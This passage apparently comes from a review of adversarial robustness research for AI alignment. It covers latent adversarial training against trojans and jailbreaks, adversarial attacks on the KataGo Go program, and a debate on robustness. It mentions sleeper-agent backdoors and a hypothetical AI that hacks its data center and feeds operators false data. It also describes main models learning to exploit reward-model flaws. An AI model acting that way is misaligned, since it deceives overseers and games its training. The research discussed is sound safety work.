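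The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had been hurt the day before. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of these examples. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, whereas Mądry and colleagues searched for a new attack every time their network returned to an image. Because a better-run project might have achieved much more, Redwood Research saw the result as weak evidence against adversarial training.

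### Attacks inside the model

Human attackers are slow, and a program can't change text in small steps. Latent adversarial training gets around both problems by attacking the signals inside the model. Suppose the early layers, f, turn an input x into internal signals, and the later layers, g, turn those signals into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training looks for a damaging change δ to the input. Latent adversarial training looks for a damaging change to the signals:

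minimize over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

As before, θ stands for the weights, y for the right answer and L for the loss. The signals are numbers that can change gradually, so projected gradient descent works on them even when the input is text.

This might help with backdoors because the search doesn't have to find the trigger. If a backdoor switches on when a certain internal signal becomes strong, the search can strengthen that signal directly, and the model can learn to behave well anyway. Some of the resulting internal states would never arise from a real input, so the training is in one sense more demanding than real use.

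In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues thanked Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for posts about the idea. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied some of the computing power. Image researchers had also used latent adversarial training on ImageNet by 2018, so the method has roots in both alignment and image research.

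Researchers planted trojans in several models, then retrained the models on clean data with latent adversarial training and, for comparison, with ordinary adversarial training. They scored the image models on a combination of ordinary accuracy and robustness. Latent adversarial training improved this score 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, both for kinds of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by a patch. Its advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features, such as an object in the picture, and about 1% on Redwood's injury task.

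The results for a language model, Llama 2, were inconsistent. Latent adversarial training was better than ordinary adversarial training at removing eight trojans when the researchers retrained the model on one set of conversations, but worse at removing the same trojans when they used another set. Under some settings, both methods made the trojans more entrenched. The results also depended on the choice of layer, and the researchers had no principled way to limit the size of the changes they made inside the network, because the significance of a given size is hard to interpret.

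Sheshadri and colleagues gave the search a specific goal. Instead of any wrong answer, it looks for a change that produces a chosen bad response, ỹ:

minimize over δ the value of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

The model then learns to give a good response despite that change. This table shows how often selected jailbreaks succeeded against Llama 3. The last column gives the results for refusal training combined with attacks on the model's internal signals, including its numerical representation of the input words.

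| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Added string from the attack by Zou and colleagues | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

After latent adversarial training, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In tests on Llama 2, the method needed less than 1/700 as much computation as adversarial training on text attacks. But the researchers still found jailbreaks by hand, and adaptive attacks later succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, another defense based on internal signals. Rando and colleagues place latent adversarial training among the methods whose security nobody can analyze formally.

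Sheshadri and colleagues also suggested that their method solves the sleeper agent problem, because it removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but the developer still has to describe the bad behavior at least vaguely. The method could help someone who suspects that a model writes insecure code, but it offers much less against bad behavior that nobody has thought of. It can also make ordinary answers worse. For a backdoor triggered by the name of a houseplant, answers without the trigger scored an average of 3.56 after standard preference training and 3.08 when internal attacks were added, compared with 2.64 for the original model.

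### Superhuman Go programs

Alignment researchers could largely ignore robustness if it came automatically with ability. The board game Go was a good test of whether it does, because the best programs play far better than any person and train by playing against an opponent. The rules also limit what an attacker can do, and the attacker has a clear aim, which is to win the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker had access to the KataGo network's output for any position but not to its weights.

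The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

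KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, which stopped the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defenses. In one, attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

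This table shows how often the attackers won. "Search" is the number of steps the defender takes to explore possible continuations before each move. The 27% figure is from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that led the later work.

| Defender | Attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
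| KataGo with extra training, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with extra training, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with extra training, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with extra training, December 2023 | Unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with extra training, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
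| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses reliably stopped known attacks but not new variations. People find the different rings similar and about equally easy to handle, so the programs had apparently not learned the general idea. Even so, the defenses made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the arms-race defender in 81% of games at a search of 512, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but in only 4% at 4,096.

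Tseng and colleagues suggested that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, since it took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. A Canadian research consortium, a Quebec public fund, FAR.AI and a Lightspeed grant supported the authors. A research center at the Broad Institute had supported Wang's work on the first study.

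### What they left aside

Alignment researchers left out norm-bounded certificates, which are proofs that cover only changes up to a given size. This was mostly reasonable because jailbreaks have no natural size limit. Adversarial training with norm-bounded attacks can also backfire. In most of the image tests by Casper and colleagues, it left the classifier more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

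Rando and colleagues nevertheless thought researchers lost something when they gave up small, precise problems, because such problems let them compare methods and notice when one fails. For language models, they mentioned jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as a possible example. Erase-and-check, the defense that GARD helped fund, had already given a proof for added text of limited length in 2023, which made it one of the program's more useful results for anyone who wanted a precise problem of this kind.

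Patch defenses were of little use to researchers who studied text chatbots. They may be more relevant to AI agents, because someone who hides instructions in a single web page controls only part of what the agent reads, much as a sticker covers only part of a picture. PatchCleanser's method of masking each part of a picture in turn and comparing the answers would still be hard to adapt, because if a user's question depends on one email, masking that email will change the answer even when there is no attack.

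Alignment researchers used image benchmarks more as a warning than as a measure of their own progress. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini warned them that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and had made very limited progress (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Carlini gave the example of a defense from a top security conference whose accuracy seemed to rise to about 100% under attack. Changing one character of code reversed the direction of the attack and cut the accuracy to 5%. Carlini was too pessimistic in saying that progress on CIFAR-10 had leveled off after 2020, since the leading score rose by several points between 2021 and 2024.

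The lack of formal threat models did more harm. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but didn't think anyone could do that for a language model defense. Alignment researchers could not simply copy the image researchers' rules, but they did better where success was easy to define. The Go studies specified what the attacker could see and do, and measured robustness partly by the computing power an attack required.

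### Does a badly motivated system need an attacker?

The remaining dispute is about how much robustness matters for alignment. One side holds that the worst disasters would take skill to cause. Redwood Research gave the example of an AI system that hacks into its own data center and feeds the operators false data so that everything looks normal. A system would not do this by accident, and one that didn't want to do it could easily avoid it. On this view, developers should worry mainly about what a system is trying to do, because a system with bad aims is dangerous even without an attacker, and more dangerous than a well-meaning system that misreads a strange input.

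Redwood used this argument to criticize its own experiment. The injury classifier could fail just because it didn't understand a sentence, so a larger model might have done better without researchers learning much about alignment. But Redwood still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent catastrophic failures, and wanted to test it on tasks where only a capable model could fail.

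FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) accepts that a well-intentioned system that others can exploit is not necessarily dangerous and might be able to fix itself, but it objects on the question of how a system gets its aims. Developers often train a main model with the help of another model, such as a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate an answer. If the helper model has exploitable flaws, the main model may learn to exploit them.

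Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000. Someone who checks a few typical answers will probably never notice. But a training process that tries 10,000 answers will find about ten overrated ones, and because it reinforces the highest-scoring answers, it will teach the main model to produce more like them. The training searches for the reward model's mistakes much as an attacker would, even though no one intends an attack.

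FAR.AI rated several alignment methods by how able the main model would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have:

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems help people judge the main model | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Copies of an imitating model work together, and a new model learns from them | High | Low | Medium |
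| Tools that only inspect the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them is sound. The objection is strongest when the helper's score directly shapes the main model. It is weaker for a one-time inspection, because the main model can't keep trying until it passes. People can also correct a reward model during training, though FAR.AI worried that the main model might find new flaws faster than people could fix them.

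Defenders of the first view could reply that future overseers will be capable enough to avoid such mistakes. The Go results are evidence against this, since KataGo was far better than people and still missed a trick that people can see. But Go is one narrow game, and the programs learned it mainly by playing against themselves, so a more general system might fail less often. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

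Alignment researchers and adversarial machine learning researchers both have reason to care about rare inputs. A system with bad aims might behave well in every test and act on those aims only when it recognizes an opportunity, much as the sleeper agent responded to the date. Its testers would face much the same problem as someone looking for a backdoor. Carlini argued that if a deliberate attacker cannot make a model misbehave, chance will not do it either. That is a good argument about accidents, but it does not cover a model that misbehaves only on a particular signal. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are the extreme case, since nobody without the key can trigger them.

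The two sides are closer on what to do next. FAR.AI considered robustness essential, but it was more excited about alignment methods that would still work if some of the models involved were exploitable, because many researchers already worked on robustness and had made only modest progress. Carlini similarly advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first. Training the main model to imitate human examples comes fairly close to what FAR.AI wanted, since it gives the model little reward for fooling anyone, but FAR.AI expected that method to stop improving at about human ability.
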